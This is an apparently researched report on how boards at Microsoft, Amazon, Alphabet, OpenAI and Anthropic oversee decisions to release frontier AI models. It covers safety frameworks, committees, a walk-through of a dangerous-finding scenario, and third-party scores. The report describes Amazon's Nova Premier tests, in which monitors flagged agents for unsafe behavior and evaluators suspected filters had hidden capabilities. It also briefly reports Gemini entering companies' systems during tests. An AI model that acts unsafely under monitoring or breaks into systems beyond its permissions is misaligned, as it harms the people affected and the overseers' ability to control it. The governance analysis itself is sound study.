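There is no public record of the trustees using their influence over the board against management. They have not publicly removed a director over a safety dispute or objected to a release. The trust contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), but the company published that report itself. The public record would look the same whether the trustees persuade executives in private or never disagree with them, and the directors they elect have so far given outsiders no clearer evidence.

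## Microsoft and Amazon: executives decide and general committees oversee

Amazon's frontier AI safety framework doesn't mention its board of directors, and Microsoft's mentions "board oversight" once. At both companies, executives decide whether to release a model. Neither framework creates anything like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's trust. Directors have to rely on the ordinary arrangements of a large listed company, such as committees that oversee many subjects, internal auditors and briefings from management.

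### What Amazon does with a dangerous finding

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in 2025, sets a threshold for each of three dangers. A model crosses the first if it could teach someone without expertise to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the second if it could help a moderately skilled attacker discover valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. It crosses the third, for automated AI research, only if it could completely replace human researchers in building AI that poses severe risks.

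Amazon's testers first measure a model's maximum capabilities, then test whether its safeguards hold. If the model exceeds a threshold, they send a report to the senior vice president for the team that developed it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon's senior leadership reviews the proposed safeguards and the evidence that they work, and must approve the safeguards before deployment. It also considers the safeguard tests as part of a "go/no-go decision". Amazon promises not to deploy a model with inadequate safeguards until it has added better ones.

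The senior vice president has an interest in launching a model that their team built. The security chief and the lawyers may be more cautious, but the framework gives neither an explicit veto. It also does not specify whether "senior leadership" means these three recipients or a wider group that includes the chief executive. If they disagreed about a launch, no rule would require anyone to refer the dispute to a director.

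Only a result above a threshold triggers the report. Amazon reviews other results "during launch processes" but doesn't say who reviews them. So even if Amazon added a director to the report's recipients, that director might never hear about a model that came close to a threshold.

The framework's commitments also concern public release. Amazon tests models during training but sets no condition under which it would stop training a model or using it internally.

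Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year. It was still relying on it in October 2025, when it answered a questionnaire for a G7 reporting scheme. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Amazon answered a question about how it had built AI risk management into its governance by describing a central Responsible AI Governance team that works with similar teams across the company. The answer does not mention the board or a committee of directors.

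### The Nova Premier evaluation

Amazon's evaluation of Nova Premier, then its most capable model, shows how much testing and review can happen when a model stays below the thresholds. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) tested the model for all three dangers and concluded that it was safe for public release. They all worked for Amazon's responsible AI group, but two outside organizations reviewed parts of the evidence, Nemesys Insights on weapons and METR on automated research.

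The biology results were the least reassuring. Nemesys asked Nova Premier 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts independently scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the questions and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it definitely should not answer. Krishna and colleagues put this failure rate at 61%. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

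Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons. It based this on what the paper calls a "limited exploratory analysis".

Amazon's own security teams tried to get the model to write malware that could evade detection and to find unknown flaws in open-source software. They judged that the model met the company's safety requirements. It had more security knowledge than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but was no better at solving practical hacking challenges.

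To assess automated research, Amazon had groups of AI agents collaborate on simulated projects while other models monitored them for unsafe behavior. The monitors flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's agents, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's. Amazon reviewed the flagged cases and found none that crossed a threshold. METR agreed that Nova Premier could not yet automate AI research. But Amazon's content filters had been running during the simulations, so METR recommended repeating some tests without them, in case the filters had hidden some of the model's capabilities.

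The paper gives the evaluators' conclusion that the model was safe, which is an input to senior leadership's go/no-go decision. It names no executive, committee or director who approved the release. Readers also can't tell whether anyone objected or whether the leaders waited for the extra tests.

Amazon found that Nova Premier had crossed no threshold, so its framework did not require the special report to senior leadership or to the board. The release may well have been right, and both outside reviewers supported Amazon's conclusions in their own areas. But a director without training in biology could still have asked why the model had answered 44 questions it should have refused, or whether an exploratory study was enough to rule out the danger.

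### How Microsoft decides

Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as OpenAI's, in February 2025 and revised it a year later. Staff screen advanced models by testing general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, at several stages of development and at least every six months. If a model does well enough to suggest dangerous abilities, it goes through a deeper assessment, which rates it low, medium, high or critical for each danger.

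In biology, for instance, a model is rated high if it meaningfully helps someone with a general scientific education develop and deliver a known threat. Microsoft must then add safeguards and test the model again. It can release the model only if the rating falls to medium or low. If it can't reduce the risk enough, it will pause both development and deployment, which goes further than Amazon's commitment.

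The test results then go to the executive officers in charge of Microsoft's AI governance program, or to their delegates, with a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation has to include arguments that the safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can release it securely. The officers or delegates make the final decision and also judge whether the staff made a "good faith attempt" to discover what the model could do.

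Microsoft's framework sets no minimum rank for a delegate. Executives could decide the hard cases themselves, but the framework does not require them to, even for a model that was at the critical level before Microsoft added safeguards.

Microsoft can also consider how much a model adds to the tools people already have, including models that anyone can download. This form of marginal risk analysis sometimes requires a board vote at Anthropic, but at Microsoft it is an ordinary part of the assessment, and executives can accept it without a board vote.

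Microsoft's framework mentions directors only once, where it is made subject to the company's wider corporate governance, "including independent internal audit and board oversight". It does not require anyone to send the board test results or tell it about releases. Microsoft's planned response to serious incidents includes reports to regulators and affected customers "as appropriate", but not to directors. Employees can raise concerns anonymously, but there is no guarantee that a director will see them.

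Directors have no stated role in changing Microsoft's framework. The Chief Responsible AI Officer, an executive, reviews each update before the company adopts it, and Microsoft publishes material revisions within 30 days. The February 2026 revision added two dangers: loss of control over a model, and models that manipulate people on a large scale. Microsoft has not yet defined rating levels for either one and is still researching how much risk to accept, so a director would have no fixed limit against which to check an executive's decision about these dangers.

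### The committee that oversees AI at Microsoft

Microsoft describes what "board oversight" involves only in its general governance documents. According to *Board Committees*, the board has four standing committees, each with its own charter and made up of independent directors. AI falls mainly to the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. That committee's charter, quoted in *Reporting governance and approach*, covers "privacy, digital safety, and responsible artificial intelligence" as well as environmental sustainability, antitrust, trade and national security.

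Before each annual meeting, a listed company sends its shareholders a proxy statement that describes the board and the matters up for a vote. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) describes how oversight of AI is divided among several groups of directors.

| Group | Part in overseeing AI | Meetings, July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | Risks to AI strategy, and cybersecurity | 6 |
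| Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | AI governance and regulation, responsible AI policies, and misuse of services | 4 |
| Audit Committee | Internal audit and the company-wide process for managing risk | 8 |

Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee receives "regular updates" from management on whether the company can design, build and use AI responsibly and meet the expectations of customers and regulators. It can give feedback and guidance on the company's policies. On the scale of five degrees of involvement, directors are informed about the AI program but not necessarily about any particular model.

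The committee oversees Microsoft's policies on ten listed subjects, including AI, climate change and responsible sourcing. It also reviews political spending and lobbying, and helps oversee the supply of data centers. Dividing its four meetings that year equally among the ten subjects would have given AI less than half a meeting, though AI probably received more because the company calls it central to its strategy. Human rights, another of the ten subjects, also involves AI. A shareholder proposal about misuse of Microsoft's AI and cloud services won more than 26% support in 2025, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

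Microsoft is much more specific about the board's oversight of cybersecurity than of AI. The full board reviews cybersecurity at least quarterly, sees the results of simulated security breaches and discusses recent incidents elsewhere in the industry. For AI, the company doesn't specify how often the board receives updates or whether they include test results. The governance pages of the 2025 proxy statement do not mention biological weapons, loss of control or the Frontier Governance Framework.

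Microsoft's definition of the committee's task may also narrow the committee's attention. The committee helps oversee non-financial regulatory risks that "may have a material impact on the Company" and on the trust of customers, employees and the public. A catastrophe traced to a Microsoft model would meet that test, but a small chance of one might not, particularly if the law allowed the model's release and most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to Microsoft.

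### Where the auditors report

Internal audit is the strongest independent check in Microsoft's arrangements. The auditors work for the company, but their job is to assess whether it manages its risks properly. They could check, for example, whether staff ran every test that the framework requires and whether a delegate had the authority to approve a release. The Audit Committee reviews their assessment every quarter and a wider assessment of the company's main risks twice a year.

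However, the auditors' findings go to the Audit Committee, while the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees AI policy. The Audit Committee examines what management has done about significant risks, "except as to those risks" that the board has kept for itself or given to another committee. Microsoft's board has done both with AI. The Audit Committee might therefore learn that staff had skipped a test but leave it to the other committee, whose members might not have seen the audit, to judge whether the model was safe.

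Directors have ways to close this gap. Every committee reports back to the full board, and in 2025 one director, John Stanton, sat on both committees. But internal auditors choose their subjects from across an enormous company, and the framework sets no schedule for auditing its use. Audits also tend to happen after a decision has been made, so they are more likely to improve later decisions than to stop the one under review.

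### Who asks the questions

Satya Nadella is both Microsoft's chief executive and the chairman of its board, and as chairman he is expected to identify key risks for the directors to review. The executives in charge of Microsoft's corporate responsibility commitments, which include responsible AI, report to its president, Brad Smith, who reports to Nadella. A warning about a dangerous model could therefore pass through a single line of management before it reached an independent director.

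Microsoft's lead independent director, a post Sandra Peterson held in 2025, has final approval of the board's agenda and can call meetings of the independent directors and authorize hiring outside advisers who report directly to the board. The committees can also hire their own advisers. A committee could therefore pay for an independent evaluation of a model without first persuading the executives who wanted to release it, but it would need to know that there was a reason for concern.

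The committee is also losing experienced members. In October 2025, its five members were Penny Pritzker (chair), Reid Hoffman, Catherine MacGregor, John Stanton and Emma Walmsley. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*, reported that Hoffman, a technology investor who co-founded LinkedIn, and Hugh Johnston, who chairs the Audit Committee, would leave the board in December. Walmsley then decided not to stand for re-election. She had no disagreement with Microsoft over its operations, policies or practices, according to 凤凰网's *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's filing.

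Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* gives December 8, 2026 as the date of the board election. The new board will have 11 members, ten of them independent. Hoffman probably knew the AI industry best of the committee's members, since MacGregor runs an energy company and Walmsley came from the drug industry. New directors may know as much, but the committee meets four times a year, so they will have few chances to learn how Microsoft tests its models before they have to question the results.

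### Whether general oversight is enough

The first argument for general committees is that they already exist and can demand information from management and call on the full board's general powers. Even at Amazon, whose framework leaves directors out, Nasdaq requires an audit committee of independent directors with a written charter, and US securities rules require the company to describe the board's role in overseeing risk. A director who heard about a dangerous model could easily raise it at an existing meeting.

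A broad remit can be useful because a model that could help build a weapon raises questions of national security, export law and public policy as much as computer science. Microsoft's committee covers all of those subjects. Directors on a specialist committee might know more about the tests but less about their consequences for the rest of the company. Specialist committees don't guarantee restraint either. OpenAI has one with much stronger powers, but outsiders can't tell whether it has ever stopped a release.

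All of these powers depend on directors learning about a problem in time, and neither company's framework ensures that they will. The gap matters less for slow questions, such as whether the company has enough testers or sensible thresholds, which a committee can take up at its next quarterly meeting. It matters a great deal for a single alarming result, because executives could receive it, add safeguards and release the model between two meetings without breaking a rule. The directors might then learn of the result from the documentation that both companies publish for customers.

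Sensible executives would probably tell the board about a truly alarming result, if only to protect themselves. Executives who have persuaded themselves that the danger is manageable would see less reason to consult the board, although an independent opinion would be most valuable then. Microsoft's directors may not be entirely detached, since the company requires them to own shares worth at least three times their basic annual retainer, but they don't run the teams whose work a delay would disrupt.

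Microsoft could reduce the problem by treating dangerous models more like cybersecurity. Before release, it could send directors every initial rating of high or critical, with the evidence for the safeguards. Few models should reach those levels, so the extra work would be small. Amazon would only need to add a director to the three recipients of its existing report. Even then, the board would not have learned about Nova Premier from that report unless Amazon also included models that came close to a threshold.

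## Alphabet: a parent company's board and Google DeepMind's framework

Alphabet's directors are further from the testing of AI models than their counterparts at Microsoft or Amazon. Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that builds Gemini, writes and applies the safety framework, while the directors sit at Google's parent company. The framework doesn't mention Alphabet's board or name anyone who approves a release. One of the board's committees could ask about a dangerous model, but Alphabet created that committee to settle an antitrust lawsuit.

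The most obvious link between Google DeepMind and Alphabet's board is Sundar Pichai, who is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet and sits on the board. He could pass a warning on to the other directors, but he also runs the business that a delay would hurt.

### From a test result to a release

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026 and was still the newest version listed on the company's *Frontier Safety* page in July. It calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for weapons of mass destruction if it could help people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

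Staff test a new frontier model before its first release outside Google, although they can skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. They set an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to get some warning. When a model reaches an alert threshold, they work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead.

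For a model that has reached a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The "appropriate governance function" then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Google can't release the model before that decision. Google DeepMind doesn't say who makes up this function or whether its members answer to the people who built the model.

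The framework's governance section is a single paragraph. It provides for "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures" but doesn't specify who receives an escalated case. Alphabet's directors may see some cases, but no published rule requires this. The framework doesn't name the "corporate governance bodies" that review changes to it, so they may or may not include the board.

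Whoever makes the decision has a lot of discretion. When judging whether criminals might misuse a model, they can use marginal risk analysis without the board vote that Anthropic sometimes requires.

Google doesn't need this approval to use a model internally after the model reaches the critical level for weapons or cyberattacks. For models that can speed up or automate AI research, high-risk internal uses also need approval. Google can continue training any of these models without it, as long as Google judges that the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) are adequately secured.

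If a model at a critical level poses a material risk to public safety that Google hasn't mitigated, Google DeepMind aims to share information with government authorities. The framework contains no similar statement about telling Alphabet's directors.

### The councils that version 3.1 leaves out

Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* summarizes its thresholds and safeguards for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and mentions no approving body. The latest version covers more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons and large-scale manipulation, and adds the approval step before release.

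Version 2.0, from February 2025, was more specific about who was involved. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), it gave three examples of bodies that would review and approve response plans: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the plans. None of the three is a committee of Alphabet's board.

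Version 3.1 names none of these councils. Google DeepMind lists a description of its governance structure among the version's additions, but readers learn less from it about who decides than from version 2.0. The councils may still do the same work. Companies reorganize often, and a document that avoids names needs fewer corrections. But without names, outsiders can't check whether the right people approved a model.

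The newsletter frontierrisk's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the new version better overall but called its governance section "thin". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* similarly criticized five developers, including Google DeepMind, for frameworks that "sometimes lack" clear decision authority.

The Trust & Compliance Council matters most to Alphabet's directors because its documented duties include assisting the board's Risk and Compliance Committee. Its members include senior vice presidents who report to Pichai. If Google DeepMind still sends response plans to this council, some of the executives who inform the committee will have seen them.

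### Which directors oversee AI

Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) said that regular reports from the board's Audit and Compliance Committee and from senior management kept the board "deeply involved" in overseeing AI.

The committee no longer has this responsibility. On October 22, 2025, the board renamed it the Audit Committee and moved much of its compliance work to a new Risk and Compliance Committee. Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* now assigns the Audit Committee risks related to finance and infrastructure reliability. The new committee's charter, *Risk and Compliance Committee*, covers the main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. Neither charter mentions AI.

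Shareholders led by the pension plan of the United Church of Canada asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to the Audit Committee's charter. The board opposed the proposal, which could not pass without the founders' votes, and described its existing arrangements in reply. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, noted that this was the first time Alphabet had clarified those arrangements since the restructuring. The table draws on that reply and on meeting figures elsewhere in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

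| Group | Part in overseeing AI | Meetings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | AI strategy and risk | 8 |
| Risk and Compliance Committee | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including AI "as needed" | 1 (created in October) |
| Audit Committee | Financial risks and the reliability of infrastructure | 13 |
| Compensation Committee | AI talent | 5 |

The Risk and Compliance Committee's charter excludes any risk that the full board oversees directly. Alphabet describes AI risk as a matter for the full board, so the committee might reasonably leave oversight of a dangerous model to the other directors. Alphabet prefers broad charters because they let committees adapt as risks change, but such charters don't require any particular director to ask about test results.

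Alphabet reports that AI strategy comes up "regularly and extensively" at full board meetings. In its reply to the shareholders, the company doesn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework or any test result or safety case that directors reviewed. Elsewhere in the proxy statement, it writes that internal committees including members of "Google's senior management and our Board" oversee its methods for managing AI risk. Those board members could include independent directors, or they could be only Pichai and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who are also directors.

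Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington are the only members of both the Audit Committee and the Risk and Compliance Committee, and Ferguson chairs both. This avoids the problem at Microsoft, where audit findings and AI policy go to largely different groups of directors. But the three already had 13 audit meetings in 2025, and all have senior jobs elsewhere, Ferguson and Chávez at investment firms and Washington at Salesforce.

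The board's scientific expertise is mostly on other committees. John Hennessy, the board's chair, is a computer scientist. Frances Arnold is a professor of bioengineering and biochemistry and could probably judge a biological-weapons evaluation better than most directors of an AI company. Neither is on the risk committee, but both can attend its meetings because Alphabet opens committee meetings to every director.

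Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee can investigate any matter brought to its attention, with full access to the company's records and employees. Like Microsoft's committees, it can hire its own advisers. Its charter gives it no power to delay a release, so it would have to take an alarming result to the full board.

### The lawsuit behind the new committee

In his letter to shareholders in the 2026 proxy statement, Hennessy wrote that the new committee reflected the board's "commitment to robust oversight". But Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, had called the committee "a hundred percent this lawsuit" in court and said he didn't believe the company would have agreed to it otherwise (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2025).

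Two public pension funds, one for Detroit's police and firefighters and the other for Bucks County employees, sued Alphabet's directors and several executives in December 2021. The funds sued on Alphabet's behalf, as shareholders can in a derivative suit, and alleged that the defendants had breached their duties over anticompetitive practices at Google. The defendants denied wrongdoing.

Both sides signed a settlement in May 2025 after three rounds of mediation. Alphabet's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) required the board to create the Risk and Compliance Committee. It also required the company to maintain the Trust & Compliance Council, which must meet at least quarterly, and to spend at least $500 million on compliance over a period of up to ten years. Most of the terms last for at least four years.

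The judge, Rita Lin, doubted how much this would achieve. In *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing*, Lin (2025) pointed out that the $500 million was a total, not an addition to existing spending. She also asked how a committee meant to notify directors of problems would help, given the funds' claim that directors had ignored repeated warnings because insiders controlled the board. Her question applies equally to AI safety, because a better reporting line is useful only if the directors who receive the reports are willing to act on them.

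At the hearing in July, Lin compared the spending promise to guaranteeing her teenage son an allowance of $15 when he already got $20. Feldman told her that Alphabet had spent $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024 on a project to centralize compliance. Spread evenly over ten years, $500 million is $50 million a year, less than that one project cost in 2024. Feldman expected the company to spend the $500 million much sooner, and said it had taken only five years to nearly use up an earlier ten-year commitment of $310 million.

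Lin saw "real value" in the committee, although it didn't directly address the alleged control by insiders. She gave the lawsuit less credit for the other reforms because government investigations had probably prompted them. Alphabet accepted in its *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that it might have adopted some of these reforms anyway, but argued that the settlement would oblige it to keep them.

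Lin gave final approval on September 30, 2025, and awarded the funds' lawyers $37 million of the $80 million they wanted, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. She entered the final judgment on October 22, the day the board adopted the new charters. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reported that the court would keep jurisdiction over enforcement. Counting from the approval date, Alphabet must keep the committee until at least September 2029, and the committee must receive an update on the board reforms by the end of March 2027.

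The settlement doesn't concern frontier AI. The funds complained about Google's conduct in search, advertising and its app store, and the main terms don't require anyone to test a model or show the results to a director. Feldman suggested that most of the $500 million might eventually go to AI regulation in Europe. That spending could help Google comply with European rules without giving directors any say over a model's release.

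The case does show that outsiders can change the structure of a board, even when the company's founders control most of the votes. But the pension funds had help that critics of an unreleased model would lack. Governments were already pursuing Google, and during the settlement talks Alphabet gave the funds more than a million pages that Google had produced for the Texas attorney general. The funds sued over harm they said had already occurred, and getting the new committee took almost four years.

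### What directors may have heard about Gemini

In September 2026, press reports revealed that Gemini had entered companies' systems during tests. Alphabet had published its proxy statement in April, so the statement contains nothing about what directors learned of these incidents or when. The board could explain its role in the next annual statement, which is probably due in spring 2027.

Google DeepMind's framework did not require anyone to inform the directors. Under the framework, information about incidents after a model's release can lead staff to revise a safety case, and important revisions go to the same unnamed "governance function" that approves releases. The Risk and Compliance Committee could have opened its own investigation once its members knew about the break-ins, even if they knew only from the news.

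## One dangerous finding followed through all five companies

If all five companies got the same alarming test result, only OpenAI's directors could count on a briefing, because OpenAI has promised one to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) for major releases. It hasn't said how long before launch the briefing would come. At the other four companies, the published rules wouldn't stop executives from releasing the model before any independent director heard about the result. If executives justified the release by arguing that competitors' models were just as dangerous, they might need a board vote at Anthropic, but not at the other companies.

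### The scenario

A company has finished training a model. Tests show that it can guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making and spreading a known disease agent, which they couldn't have done alone. Staff add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions. After more testing, they conclude that the safeguards are adequate by a narrow margin. The chief executive wants to launch next week.

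The companies might classify this finding differently. In the excerpts METR collected, Microsoft's and OpenAI's thresholds both cover help for someone with a basic technical education, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree as an example. Amazon's threshold is arguably harder to cross, since a non-expert must be able to succeed reliably. If the graduate usually failed at the last step, Amazon would not have to send its senior leaders a special report. To keep the comparison fair, this section assumes that the model crosses every company's threshold.

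None of the five frameworks expressly requires staff to report a close call on safeguards to the directors. Directors who heard about the narrow margin anyway would have little to measure it against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies, and all got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. The companies' thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions.

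### The week before launch

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a staff body, reviews the test results and the evidence for the safeguards. It recommends release, and the chief executive agrees. The Safety and Security Committee should then be briefed, since a model this dangerous would presumably count as a major release. The briefing would only make sense before launch, because the committee's main power is to delay a release. If members are worried, they can require a halt even though the safeguards met the framework's standard. It is unclear whether the launch needs their approval or can go ahead unless they object, because OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines their approval right.

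The committee could also get information that isn't in the briefing. According to METR's excerpts, OpenAI keeps a record of the reports the SAG receives and the reasons for its decision, and the SSC can demand reports from management. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, apart from highly sensitive parts. A worried researcher could therefore learn how narrow the margin was and tell a committee member.

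At Anthropic, the chief executive needs the agreement of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an employee, but no director has to know about the launch in advance. The board formally receives the company's reasoning with the next Risk Report, which could be up to six months away. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) might hear sooner, in one of its regular briefings, but it can't order a delay. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds it unclear whether the board or the LTBT can veto the executives' decision after receiving it. If the board found out in time, it could still use its general authority over the chief executive.

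Anthropic's policy also leaves the two executives room to accept a narrow margin. The company promises to maintain or improve its existing protections for this kind of weapon. It expects these protections to keep individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't guarantee that.

At Microsoft, once staff have brought the model's rating down from high to medium or lower, the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates decide whether to release it, even though the chief executive wants the launch. The board committee that oversees responsible AI meets about four times a year, so it might not hear about the model for three months, and then perhaps only in a general update.

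At Amazon, the finding goes to a senior vice president, the chief security officer and legal counsel, and senior leadership then decides. The framework doesn't set a point at which the board learns of the finding or the decision.

Google DeepMind's staff write a safety case, and an unnamed "governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of executives. Google wouldn't have to warn a government, because its framework provides for that only when a serious danger remains unmitigated. Alphabet's full board oversees AI risk, but no published rule requires it to discuss this model.

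One director, the chief executive, will usually know about the finding in time, but in this scenario the chief executive wants to launch.

Channels for reporting misconduct may not help, because nobody has clearly broken a rule. Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on reports that staff have violated the safety policy, but an employee who only thinks the margin is too narrow may have no violation to report. Microsoft's channels also cover general concerns about AI governance, but the company doesn't promise to pass them on to a director.

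The table shows how directors, and at Anthropic the trustees, could become involved before anyone mentions competitors. "General powers" means the authority every board has over its chief executive.

| Company | Body named in the rules | Degree of involvement | Timing | Power to stop the release | Who chooses its members | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SSC | Informed, and can stop | Briefing on major releases, with no deadline | Yes, without the full board | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Test results and reasons for the launch, but no promised account of the SSC's part |
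| Anthropic | Board and LTBT | Informed | Board: with the next Risk Report. LTBT: also in regular briefings | Board: general powers. LTBT: none | The LTBT elects most directors, and trustees elect their successors | An analysis if the model is significantly more capable, and later a redacted Risk Report |
| Microsoft | Board, in general terms | Informed about the AI program, not necessarily this model | Not specified | General powers | Shareholders | Test results and a risk rating, without sensitive details |
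| Amazon | None | Not named | Not specified | General powers | Shareholders | Safety information in the model's documentation |
| Alphabet | None | Not named | Not specified | General powers | Shareholders, with the founders holding most votes | Test results in a model card |

At four of the companies, a director who objected would have to persuade most of the board within a few days. OpenAI's committee can act without the rest of the board, which makes a halt within the week more realistic.

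### If competitors' models are just as dangerous

The chief executive could also argue that holding the model back would protect nobody, because two competitors already sell models that give the same help.

At Anthropic, the board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report if this argument plays a major role in the decision. If the board split evenly, the chief executive would normally break the tie, but he has no vote among the trustees.

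Anthropic's executives might still avoid the vote. Their staff have judged the safeguards adequate, so the executives could say that the decision is based on the safeguards and that the comparison with competitors is only supporting evidence. They would find it much harder to avoid a vote if staff had judged the safeguards slightly inadequate.

The two bodies vote on a Risk Report, but a launch between reports requires only a separate analysis of the new model. The policy doesn't make clear whether Anthropic would have to bring the next report forward and get it approved before the launch, or could launch the model and ask for approval later.

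At OpenAI, a competitor's 2026 product can't change the model's classification, because the company defines the High level by comparison with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may later relax its safeguards in response to the competitor's release if it acknowledges this publicly and meets other conditions. The public might therefore learn more than in the original scenario, but the same people would decide, and the SSC would have the same power to halt OpenAI's release.

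At Microsoft and Google, the people who decide in the original scenario could accept the argument without consulting a director. Amazon gives its directors no role in reviewing this or any other argument.

If all five companies launched on this reasoning in the same week, each could cite the other four as justification, and only Anthropic might need agreement from anyone outside management. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. A Future of Life Institute reviewer also criticized OpenAI for leaving room to adjust its requirements based on what competitors do.

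### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. The index graded nine developers but not Microsoft or Amazon. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, though not all of them graded every area. The overall score is the average across the areas, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3.

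| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |

The "governance and accountability" grade is less about boards than its name suggests. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's legal structure. The experts considered board oversight mainly under safety frameworks, where it was one of six topics within one of four indicators. They could weight the indicators as they liked, so readers can't tell from the published grades how a company did on board oversight alone.

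Some of the evidence was also old or imprecise. The index reused its summer 2025 description of Anthropic's structure, and the experts graded the company before it published the trust agreement. The index credits OpenAI's SSC with the power to reverse a decision, but the Preparedness Framework gives that power to the full board.

The index also covers two other large American developers, Meta and xAI. Meta's framework, updated in April 2026, describes the board as overseeing product and regulatory compliance but doesn't specify any power over releases. In the scenario, Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk would decide. The xAI framework that the institute assessed, from August 2025, doesn't name a board or anyone else as deciding whether to release a model.

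### SaferAI's scores and METR's comparison

In a December 2025 study for SaferAI, a nonprofit specializing in AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues compared twelve frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. A score of 0% means that a framework doesn't mention a practice, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which described an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

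The median company scored 20% on risk governance, while a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 75%. This gap was the widest in any part of the study. One explanation in the study is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but may still have to invent ways of analyzing AI risks. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer.

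The criteria don't always separate directors from executives. In a list that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, one criterion is whether a company has a system for reporting risks "to senior management and the Board". Amazon's rule covers reporting to senior management but not to the board, and reporting to the board is what matters in the scenario. On the list's separate score for oversight, the best of five companies got 50% and two got 0%.

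Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether companies had made commitments, not how good those commitments were, and that companies may behave differently in practice. A company can earn points for a committee that approves every release without reading the evidence, but it earns none for an executive who always calls a director about a dangerous model unless it has put that practice in writing.

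METR's comparison, also from December 2025, quotes the frameworks side by side and counts how many contain each kind of provision, but it gives no scores. Very different arrangements can count as the same kind of provision. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates the final decision on a product to the chief scientist, while at Naver the board can make the final decision on a risk. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's index, the comparison covers Microsoft and Amazon and quotes their rules on who decides. But it predates the current frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

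## What shareholders, courts and regulators can do through a board

People outside an AI company can put pressure on the directors who oversee whether it releases a dangerous model, though they can't make that decision themselves. Shareholders can vote on how the board works, inspect some of its records and sue directors who neglect their duties. Regulators can ask who is responsible for safety and fine a company that breaks its own rules.

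| Route | Who can use it | What it can compel | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
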